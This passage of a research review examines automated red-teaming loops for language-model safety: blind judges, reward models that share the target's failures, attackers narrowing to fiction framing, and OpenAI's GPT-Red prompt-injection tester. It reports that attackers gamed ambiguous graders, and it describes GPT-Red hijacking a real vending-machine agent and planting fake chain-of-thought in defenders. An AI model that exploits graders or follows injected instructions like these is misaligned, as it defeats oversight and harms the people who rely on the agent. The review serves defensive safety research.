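The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run. This suggests the students had picked up stylistic habits that their judges favoured.

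Leakage was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the related model only chose between pairs of answers and the student never copied its writing. Loops that train only on scores may therefore be less exposed to leakage than loops that train on another model's answers. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or safety verdicts.

### Evidence that the judge never sees

Judges can also make the same mistake because they all lack the necessary evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It found a passage that gave a price per square foot, but answered that the cost could not be determined. A judge given only this answer found no error in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the error when it was also given the passage.

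A validator can miss an error because it lacks the relevant evidence (a blind spot of information) or because it hasn't learned what the evidence means (a blind spot of training). Suppose a medical chatbot with access to a patient's record recommends ibuprofen, even though the record mentions kidney disease. A validator that sees only the answer can't detect that it is dangerous for this patient. If the developer adds the record and the validator still passes the answer, it has a blind spot of training. A panel of very different models can help with that, but if every validator receives the same incomplete input, they all have the same blind spot of information.

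Kumar and colleagues then tested what happens when a model acts on the judge's reports. The model wrote an answer, the judge listed the answer's faults, and the model revised it. A program scored the results, so another judge's errors could not affect the measurement. In the tests of instructions and arithmetic, the "blind" judge saw only the answer. In the test of factual questions, it also saw the question, but not the source material.

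| After one revision | Instructions: requirements met | Factual questions: correct | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, the blind judge's reports were worse than no report. The model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when given the reports, but fixed 98 and broke 56 when simply asked to revise. Most of the damage came from false complaints, or from edits that responded to them and broke something else. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 68.3%.

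The results of the other two tests are less clear. On factual questions, using the blind judge worked about as badly as having no report. On arithmetic, the loss with the blind judge could be due to chance, and a plain request to revise caused a much larger loss.

Judging instruction-following was also unusually hard for the blind judge, because it couldn't see the user's request. In a follow-up, the judge saw the request but not the detailed requirements, which might be in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Blind reports from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also worsened results on instructions and factual questions.

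A more capable judge did not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues measured this outside the revision loop, using 1,100 claims and three judges ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document (guessing would give 50%) and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. This suggests that a stronger judge would not make up for missing evidence inside the loop either, but testing that directly would require running the loop with the strongest judge.

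None of these experiments changed any model's weights. In a safety loop, the blind judge's false complaints would become training data, so the damage could last beyond a single answer.

Giving a judge more material can make it less accurate. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%, because it flagged many accurate sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference and treated facts missing from it as errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) focuses on cases where judges without sources are likely to accept the same false claim, and has those acceptances checked against evidence.

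### Failures shared by the target and its reward model

In a safety loop, errors that the validator shares with the target are especially harmful. Suppose that 10% of the target's answers are harmful and the validator usually misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two models' errors are unrelated, 1% of the target's answers will be harmful and undetected. But if the target mostly fails on kinds of harm that the validator doesn't recognise either, the validator might miss half of the harmful answers, which would raise that share to 5%. Testing the validator on another model's answers wouldn't reveal this higher miss rate.

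Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, built a system to find and repair such failures. A model called the Safety Mentor writes a deceptive request, together with one harmful and one safe answer to it. The target answers the request, and a judge scores that answer for harm. The reward model's scores then show whether it can tell harmful answers from safe ones. ARES sorts the failures into three types:

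- **Type A:** the reward model favours a harmful answer, but the target doesn't produce one.
- **Type B:** the target gives a harmful answer, and the reward model recognises it as harmful.
- **Type C:** the target gives a harmful answer, and the reward model rewards it.

ARES repairs the reward model first, using Type A and Type C failures. It then trains the target against the repaired reward model, using requests from Type B and Type C. If the order were reversed, the target would learn from a reward model that still failed to recognize some unsafe responses.

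The share of safe answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 target rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench, while mistaken refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%. Repairing the reward model probably contributed to the safety gain. Repairing only the target with 3,000 ARES requests brought its HarmBench score to 86%, while the full method, which also repairs the reward model, reached 91% with 2,000 samples.

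A second search for failures succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%. But ARES can identify a Type C failure only if its judge catches a harm that both the target and the reward model missed. If the judge makes the same mistake, the system records no failure. Identifying a Type A failure depends less on the judge, because the mentor wrote the harmful answer on purpose.

The target, the reward model, the main mentor and the judge were all based on Qwen models, which makes shared errors more likely. In the team's checks, a mentor from a different model family gave similar results, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with at least 97% of the judge's labels on a sample of 100 answers. Three human researchers agreed with every "safe" label in the sample and with 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

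The human check is good evidence that the judge wasn't missing a large share of obvious harms, but it covered only 100 answers. If half of them were labeled "safe", finding no mistakes among those 50 would still be compatible with about 6% of "safe" labels being wrong. The answers also came from the search before the repair, so the check doesn't show how well the judge handles the repaired target's answers.

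### When an ensemble helps

Low agreement between judges can make them look more independent than they are. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score answers from 15 adversarial conversations on a scale from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). Across 112 rounds, pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time.

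Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't change whether the answer was safe. All three judges agreed on each of the four successful attacks. But without human labels, the study can't show whether the judges were right when they agreed or whether all three missed other harmful answers. Each model also judged its own answers, but the sample was too small to show whether it favoured them.

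The best argument for an ensemble is that a developer often doesn't know which judge is best, and an ensemble reduces the effect of any one judge's weaknesses. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0%, well above the average judge's 67.5% but almost the same as the best judge's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Verga and colleagues' 2024 study reported better results for panels, but Kohli notes that it compared them with the average judge. Averaging also helped in Sarr's small experiment by avoiding one bad run.

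Kohli tried cleverer ways to combine the judges' votes to correct for shared errors, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Choosing less similar judges looks more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench test, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. But a vote of all eleven models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the weaker judges added errors of their own.

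Some developers use disagreement between judges to decide which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 29 of them. Checking only split votes would have missed all of these errors, so people also need to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

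## Loss of variety in the automated tester

People who check a validator's verdicts see only the target's answers to the tester's prompts. If the tester stops trying a kind of attack, nobody learns how the target would respond to it. A falling attack success rate can therefore mean that the target is safer, that the tester has become weaker or less varied, or that the validator misses more harm. For example, the success rate of MART's tester fell sharply over the last two rounds, but that alone doesn't show why.

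A developer can separate the explanations by changing one part of the loop at a time:

1. Run attacks saved from the first round against the current target. If they succeed less often than they did at first, the target has become safer against those attacks.
2. Run the current tester against a saved copy of the original target. If it succeeds less often than the original tester did, the tester has become weaker.
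3. Compare the variety of the tester's current attacks with the variety of its early ones.
4. Have people grade a sample of the answers that the validator passed in each round. If more of them turn out to be harmful, more harm is getting past the validator.

People should also grade some of the answers from the first two steps, because a validator that misses more harm makes any target look safer. The saved attacks need to be ones the target never trained on, because it may have memorised those it did.

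Step 3 is still necessary after a strong result in step 2. Suppose a tester now presents every harmful request as part of a story. The original target never learned to resist this, so the tester does very well against it. The current target has learned to resist stories, but may be as vulnerable as before to every other kind of attack.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs through repeated variation and selection, ran into similar problems when they let two populations evolve against each other. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) traces one of the main difficulties to *intransitive superiority*, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

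Loss of variety can lead to *cycling*, in which both sides keep returning to old strategies. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If one population plays paper too often, the other does better by playing more scissors. The first population then shifts to rock, and the second to paper. Each change helps against the current opponent, but neither population becomes a better player. In one of the paper's simulations, a full cycle took about 40 generations. A safety loop could cycle in the same way if the model under test learned to resist attacks framed as stories but became more vulnerable to role play, then learned to resist role play but became vulnerable to stories again.

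*Forgetting* is the loss of a skill that the current opponent no longer tests. A target might learn to refuse harmful requests hidden in translation tasks, then lose this ability over several rounds in which the tester sends none. Forgetting can contribute to cycling, but it can also happen when the tester never returns to the old attack.

*Disengagement* occurs when one side gets so far ahead that the results no longer separate its better opponents from its worse ones. If a target refuses all 16 attacks in a batch, every attack scores 0, and the tester can't learn which came closest to working.

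Scores against the current opponent don't reveal any of these problems. As Cartlidge and Bullock point out, the standard of comparison changes whenever the opponent does, so a graph of these scores over time can't distinguish progress from cycling or random change.

### How a reward for success narrows the attacks

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, reported a loss of variety in AdvGRPO, a system that trains a tester and a target in turn. It uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several outputs for the same prompt and learns from how they compare. In the basic method, each output has an *advantage*:

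(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a tester writes eight attacks for one harmful request, and each earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Four of the five attacks that use a story succeed, and so does one of the three that use role play. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to about +1.8 for the story attacks and −1.8 for the role-play attacks, so training moves the tester towards stories, although role play sometimes works too. Once the tester writes only stories, it has no role-play results to learn from, and the reward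 does not encourage it to try anything else.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tester that they trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. In the attacks they inspected, the tester almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

A narrow tester may also leave the target vulnerable to other kinds of attack. After training against the 14-billion-parameter tester, a smaller Qwen2.5 target's attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a set of prompts that ask the model to take on a persona without rules. AdvGame's target did equally well on HarmBench but had an attack success rate of 10.3% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain their target's weaker result on DAN. They stopped training once the attack reward levelled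 off, so that the target would not overfit to the tester's few strategies.

The paper's detailed comparison of variety covers only testers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, although the paper presents loss of variety as a problem for joint training too. The comparison also leaves out the untrained tester, so it can't show how much variety training removed.

### A replication with an untrained baseline

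*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the loss of variety during joint training. The tester was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the target was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In each of 12 rounds, the tester trained twice and the target once. Each time the tester trained, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. It was rewarded only for attacks that HarmBench's classifier judged successful. The target then learned to prefer a short refusal to its harmful answers.

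After every tester update, Tava had the tester write eight attacks for each of 26 requests that were not in its training set. A separate model turned each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each request, Tava averaged the distance between every pair of valid attacks. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) is the sum of these averages for the trained tester divided by the sum for the untrained one. An ADR of 1 means that the tester's attacks are as varied by this measure as they were before training. In the second run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last checkpoint, giving an ADR of 0.60.

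Tava fixed the criterion for a loss of variety before training. ADR and its entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, meaning a loss of at least a quarter. Five further conditions ruled out a tester that had simply stopped working or a target that had learned to refuse everything:

- The success rate of the tester's first attack on each request, measured against the frozen original target, had to rise by at least 10 percentage points.
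- The attacks had to cover at least 90% of the requests.
- No more than 5% of the attacks could be invalid.
- The current target's refusals of harmless requests could rise by no more than 5 points.
- The target had to have trained at least twice.

All three runs met the criterion at round 12, but none did at the earlier checks.

| Measurement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
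| ADR at round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR at round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attack success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attack success at round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The testers kept about 62% of their original spread on average, while their success against the frozen target rose by 58 to 81 points. A developer who looked only at success would have missed the loss of variety.

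The exact size of the loss is less certain. Tava stopped at round 12, partly to save money, after seeing that all three intervals had fallen below 0.75 at the 22nd tester update. This *data-dependent stop* can exaggerate the effect, because the experiment is more likely to end when the effect looks large. ADR did fluctuate, rising in the first run from 0.66 after update 16 to 0.83 after update 18. Tava drew new attacks for the final check, but they came from the same testers and requests, and 47% to 74% of the texts matched those from the previous checkpoint. The downward trend is better supported, since ADR fell fairly steadily in all three runs after an early rise in two of them.

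Attack length accounts for some of the decline. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR at round 12 was 0.68 to 0.72. The upper ends of the intervals ranged from 0.751 to 0.843. All were below 1, but none of the runs would have met the criterion on this measure.

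The share of successful attacks that used fiction or a hypothetical situation also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. However, runs with almost the same ADR ended with quite different mixes of strategies. Fiction and hypothetical situations made up 79% of successes at the end of the first run but only 32% at the end of the third. ADR measures how much the attacks on a single request differ, so a developer also needs to count the kinds of attack in use. Tava's automated labels give only a rough count, because they came from the same embedding model and nobody checked them by hand.

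The experiment reproduces a loss of variety in a tester and target that train together. It doesn't include a version with a frozen target, so it can't show whether joint training caused the loss, slowed it or made no difference.

### Self-RedTeam's safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* makes the strongest theoretical case for training the tester and target together. In its system, Self-RedTeam, a single model acts as the tester by rewriting a harmful or harmless request, then acts as the target by answering the rewritten version. The model can reason before writing in either role, but it can't see that reasoning when it plays the other role.

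The theorem treats this as a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The target scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. According to the theorem, a target at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely. The proof works by contradiction:

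1. Suppose that some prompt still draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium.
2. The tester could send that prompt every time, which would give the target −1, the lowest possible score.
3. The tester can't improve on its equilibrium strategy, so the target must already be scoring −1 on average.
4. But the target could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It can therefore do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

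**Reaching equilibrium.** The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. An approximate equilibrium would still limit unsafe answers. If neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy, the same argument gives the target an average score of at least −2ε on every prompt. With ε = 0.05, and a score of 0 for every safe answer, at most 10% of the answers to any prompt would be unsafe. But measuring ε would require finding the best possible attack, which is what the tester was supposed to do. If training cycles instead of settling near an equilibrium, the theorem gives no limit on unsafe answers.

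In experiments, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 74.2% to 37.2%. That is a substantial improvement, but far from the complete safety that the theorem describes.

The proof also assumes that the target gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, and the argument then limits only the average score. If a helpful, safe answer scores +1 and a harmful one scores −1, a target that gives each half the time averages 0. The theorem doesn't rule out this behavior on prompts that the tester isn't using.

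**Attacks the tester can write.** Step 2 works only if the tester can switch to any prompt. Self-RedTeam's tester rewrites a given request in a single message, so even at equilibrium the guarantee would cover only the attacks it can write that way. The results are consistent with this limit. For the same Qwen model, the success rate of PAIR, which refines a single message, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%, although X-Teaming may just be a stronger attack.

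Using the same model as both the tester and the model under test can restrict the tester further. With Llama 3.1, the tester refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, apparently because the model's safety training carried over into that role. The Qwen testers refused about 0.1% or less.

**Scoring answers correctly.** In the theorem, a safe answer is one that the validator accepts. If the validator fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, a target at equilibrium can give such answers with any frequency. The tester has no incentive to elicit these answers because it gets no reward for them. The guarantee therefore covers only harm that the validator can detect.

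Self-RedTeam's gains also appear under judges other than its own validator. After training, fewer PAIR attacks succeeded according to HarmBench's classifier, and fewer X-Teaming attacks succeeded according to GPT-4o. These judges could still miss some of the same harmful responses that the validator misses.

The score for refusals also matters, because step 4 relies on the target being free to refuse every request. The real training penalises refusals of harmless requests. The paper treats this penalty as a limit on which strategies the target may use, but that limit rules out refusing everything. The proof would then need a different safe strategy, such as answering harmless requests safely and refusing the rest, and the target would have to tell the two apart.

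### Why the variety results differ

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, a tester trained jointly with the model under test produced more varied attacks than one trained alone against a fixed target. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each tester into 35 tactics. The tester trained alone placed the request in a detailed story or setting in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the jointly trained tester's attacks.

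They also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the mix of tactics in bits. A tester that used four tactics equally often would have an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for the jointly trained tester and 1.9 for the one trained alone.

The collapse of the tester trained alone matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw against a fixed GPT-4.1. Tava's result is also compatible with it, because Tava compared a jointly trained tester with an untrained one. If a tester kept 40% of its variety when it trained alone and 62% when it trained with a target, joint training would have preserved more variety than training alone, but the tester would still be less varied than an untrained one.

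That doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Self-RedTeam's jointly trained tester was also slightly more varied than its untrained version, scoring 0.866 against 0.832 on a measure based on embeddings. Several differences in design could explain the disagreement:

- **Hidden reasoning.** Self-RedTeam's tester reasoned before writing each attack, and the version without this step was the least varied of those tested, even though it trained jointly. Tava describes no such step.
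- **Training requests.** Self-RedTeam gave its tester about 13,000 requests to rewrite, half of them harmless. Tava's tester kept returning to the same 96 harmful ones.
- **Rewards.** Self-RedTeam also rewarded the tester for keeping the intent of the original request, while Tava rewarded only success.
- **Measurement.** Tava compared attacks on the same request. Self-RedTeam's tactic counts cover attacks on many requests, which could call for different tactics.

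Joint training probably slows the loss of variety but, as Tava's runs show, doesn't reliably prevent it. Repeating Tava's experiment with and without a frozen target, and with and without hidden reasoning, would show how much each contributes to the loss.

### Diversity rewards, more targets and archives

Rewarding variety during training is the most direct remedy, but the result depends on what the reward measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus for *entropy* (unpredictability) in the first few words of each attack. The tester used more varied settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but still wrapped each request in a harmless-looking scenario. Its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. Another method, which balanced changes in entropy without adding a bonus, left both variety and success almost unchanged.

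They propose rewarding new strategies instead of new wording, but didn't test this. Tava points to earlier methods that reward novelty directly, including *Rainbow Teaming*, which uses *quality-diversity search* to look for good attacks of many kinds instead of a single best one. Rewarding novelty can also have a Goodhart effect. In Tava's data, shorter attacks had more widely spread embeddings, so a tester rewarded for spread might learn to write shorter attacks without finding new strategies. People would need to check that attacks with high novelty scores really differed.

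Training against a population of targets could help if different attacks work on different models. GPT-Red, another automated tester, uses many defenders, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a varied pool as future work. But in their own results, a 14-billion-parameter tester trained only against GPT-4.1 succeeded on 79.1% of the AdvBench test requests against that model, and on 69.1% to 77.5% against three models it had not trained against. If a few framings work on almost every model, adding similar models to the pool would do little to push the tester toward other framings. The pool would need targets that already resist the strategies the tester uses most.

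An archive of old attacks mainly protects the target. If each round of training includes attacks from every earlier round, the target is less likely to forget how to resist them, and the tester gains less by returning to an old strategy. The archive should keep examples of every kind of attack, because a random sample would contain mostly the kind the tester currently produces most often. The archive can't supply kinds of attack that the tester never found, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest also training the target on varied attacks from outside the loop, which could help even if the tester's own attacks stay narrow.

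### Playing every checkpoint against every other

Developers can look for cycling and forgetting by saving a copy of both models after each round and running every tester against every target. SEAS tested some of these combinations. Cartlidge and Bullock trace the idea to Cliff and Miller, who in 1995 compared the best individual of each generation with its opponents from earlier generations.

The table shows invented attack success rates for a loop that cycles. Each target resists the tester from its own round but is vulnerable to a tester from another round.

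| Tester and its main strategy | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1: stories | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Tester 2: role play | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Tester 3: changes of format | 35% | 60% | 10% |

A developer who tested each target only against the tester from the same round would see a steady attack success rate of 10%. Across all three testers, the average is 35% for every target, so the target has made no overall progress. The first row also shows forgetting, as attacks that use stories succeed more often in every round after the first. In a loop that was making progress, later targets would resist all the earlier testers.

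Real results are often harder to interpret. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published charts of this kind from evolutionary computation. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None of the 22 had the regular diagonal bands that researchers expected from cycling. Their simulations showed that irregular cycling can produce a tartan pattern, but so can random change. Labelling each tester's main strategies would help distinguish cycling from random change, because cycling should bring old strategies back.

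Testing every set of attacks against every target is manageable for a small loop. One of Tava's runs produced 24 sets of 208 test attacks and 12 updated targets, so the full table would take 59,904 answers, compared with the 36,864 attacks that the tester wrote during training. However, the table can contain only attacks that one of the testers wrote, and scores only from the validator that graded them. If every tester missed the same kind of attack, a target vulnerable to it would look safe in every cell.

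## When the tester that trained a model also grades it

Developers sometimes train a model on one tester's attacks and then use the same tester to measure the result. Any kind of attack the tester doesn't produce is then missing from both the training and the measurement.

In ordinary test contamination, test items leak into the training data and the model may memorize them. In *contamination by generator*, which is less obvious, no test item appears in the training data, but the training and test items come from the same source. Removing duplicates or splitting the items at random doesn't help, because both sets still reflect what that source tends to write.

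A tester can accurately measure how often its own attacks succeed and still greatly underestimate how often real attacks would. In an invented example, a tester poses as an administrator in 80% of its attacks and hides instructions in code comments in the other 20%. After training, the target fails against 1% of the administrator attacks and 5% of the code comments, so 1.8% of the tester's new attacks succeed. Real attackers might use those two kinds for 30% and 20% of their attempts, and forge earlier parts of the conversation in the remaining half. The tester never uses forged conversations, which succeed 40% of the time, so 21.3% of real attacks would succeed.

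### A ladder of separation

A developer can separate a test from training in several ways, listed here roughly from the least separation to the most.

| What is new in the test | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Items | The target memorised particular attacks |
| Datasets | The target learned the quirks of one collection of tasks |
| Domains | The defence works only in settings the target trained on, such as email |
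| Tester | The target resists only one model's style of attack |
| Human-made cases | The target is vulnerable to attacks that models don't think of |
| Validator | The target learned to satisfy the training judge without being safe |

A test can be only partly new. If people write the cases but the judge used in training grades them, the test can still miss any harm that judge fails to recognize. Using an unrelated tester also doesn't guarantee a hard test, since its attacks might be so weak that any recent model would resist them.

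### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red is an automated tester that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used both to train and evaluate its GPT-5.6 models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GPT-Red* as the largest documented training run for language model safety. The tester specialises in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions it should not trust. A *direct* injection comes from a user trying to override the developer's rules, while an *indirect* one is hidden in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

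The team started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play against a varied group of defender models. One round works as follows:

1. The program chooses a task, a defender, a place where the attack can go, and a goal for the attacker. The goal might be to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. It then submits a final version.
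3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns a reward of 0.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. The program works out a reward for each side, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The rewards come partly from code and partly from language models. For many direct injections, a program can check whether the defender broke a rule, such as "never reveal the PIN". In indirect injections, the attacker earns its reward by achieving its goal within the rules, while the defender must ignore the attack and finish its original task. GPT-Red also trains on some requests for harmful content. For these, the team uses a rubric to score how close each answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

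Code can anchor the grading, but it can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the developer's instructions ban Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect, because the tester gains by finding faults in the grader instead of the target. An August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes improved grading that removes ambiguity and makes the grader harder to exploit.

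Some of GPT-Red's attacks had real effects that didn't depend on a grader. The team had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that GPT-Red can find real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers.

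### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The tests of the finished model differ in how independent they are of GPT-Red.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What is new | Who attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of attacks | Items | GPT-Red | Resists between just over 50% and 89% across these three kinds of test |
| One dataset withheld from each domain | Datasets | GPT-Red | As above |
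| Agentic coding tasks | Domain | GPT-Red | As above |
| New attacks on scenarios from a public competition | Scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Saved attacks from the same competition | Tester | People | Resists 100%, after one correction |

The team measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split, and good results suggest that the model learned more than the exact attacks it trained on. However, both halves still come from GPT-Red. Some attacks will also have reached the stronger half partly by luck, and would succeed less often on a second try even against a model without this training. Running an earlier model on the same half helps show how much of the result comes from training.

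During this training, GPT-5.6 encountered no prompt injections in agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs commands. Its resistance to such attacks suggests that the defence carries over to a new kind of work. However, GPT-Red had trained on coding tasks, so the domain was new only to GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red attacked several GPT models in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, whose scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on. It could refine its attacks on each model, so the test was more demanding than replaying saved attacks. The test left out the extra safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products.

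The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it cannot be compared with the 84% reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the paper. The 84% is the share of the competition's scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1, and a scenario counts as broken if any attack on it works. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, GPT-Red would break 56% of scenarios within 20 attempts. The true share is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the weakest scenarios, but a low rate per attempt can still leave many scenarios open to a persistent attacker.

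The human-written attacks come from the competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to hijack AI agents. In the evaluation of indirect injections, these attacks are the most clearly separate from GPT-Red. The organisations are less separate, because OpenAI employees co-wrote the competition paper and one of them, Xiangyu Qi, also worked on GPT-Red.

A perfect score on these attacks is less impressive than it sounds. People had succeeded on only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with GPT-Red's 84%, so their attacks were probably the weaker test. The attacks were also replayed as fixed text, not adapted to GPT-5.6. A person checked the one attack that the automatic grader recorded as successful and found that the grader was wrong. The paper mentions no similar check of the attacks recorded as failures, and checking only the recorded successes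 can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never generates. In a stronger test, people would attack GPT-5.6 directly, with time to adapt, and other people would check a sample of the results for attacks wrongly graded as successes or failures.

### A falling success rate across model releases

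OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each release, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, fails against only 0.05% of its direct injections (about one in 2,000) in environments withheld from training. According to Wallace and colleagues, earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to the training of every production model since GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's blog post dates this from GPT-5.3. On either date, several of the models in the comparison had already trained against earlier versions of the tester that measured them. The falling rate could reflect better resistance to prompt injection in general, increasing adaptation to this family of testers, or both.

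The company's tests on known attacks give another view. They measure the share of indirect attacks that each model resists.

| Model | Attacks through connected apps | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The test with connected apps no longer separates the latest models because it has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, again reports 100% on it. On the stronger attacks, Sol improved greatly but still failed 9% of the time. These attacks are indirect, so the 9% and the 0.05% measure different abilities, and neither is a general failure rate for prompt injection.

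The largest improvement in the paper is in resistance to *fake chain-of-thought* attacks, in which GPT-Red imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the planted text for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The test attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in this style. OpenAI largely repaired a serious weakness that its tester had found, but the result gives little information about attack styles the tester hasn't discovered.

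Training against a tester may help mostly with the attacks that the tester has practised. GPT-5.6's results on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content from a model, fit this view, though OpenAI treats them as provisional. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own test with jailbreaks spread over several messages, Sol performed about as well as recent models.

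None of these comparisons isolates the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. A smaller experiment in the paper comes closer. The team trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on average across the team's direct injection tests. Four of the six test sets the paper describes come entirely from trained attackers, which may have favored that defender. Separate results for TensorTrust, a set built from an online game in which people attacked and defended prompts, would show whether the same defender is also the most robust against human-made attacks.

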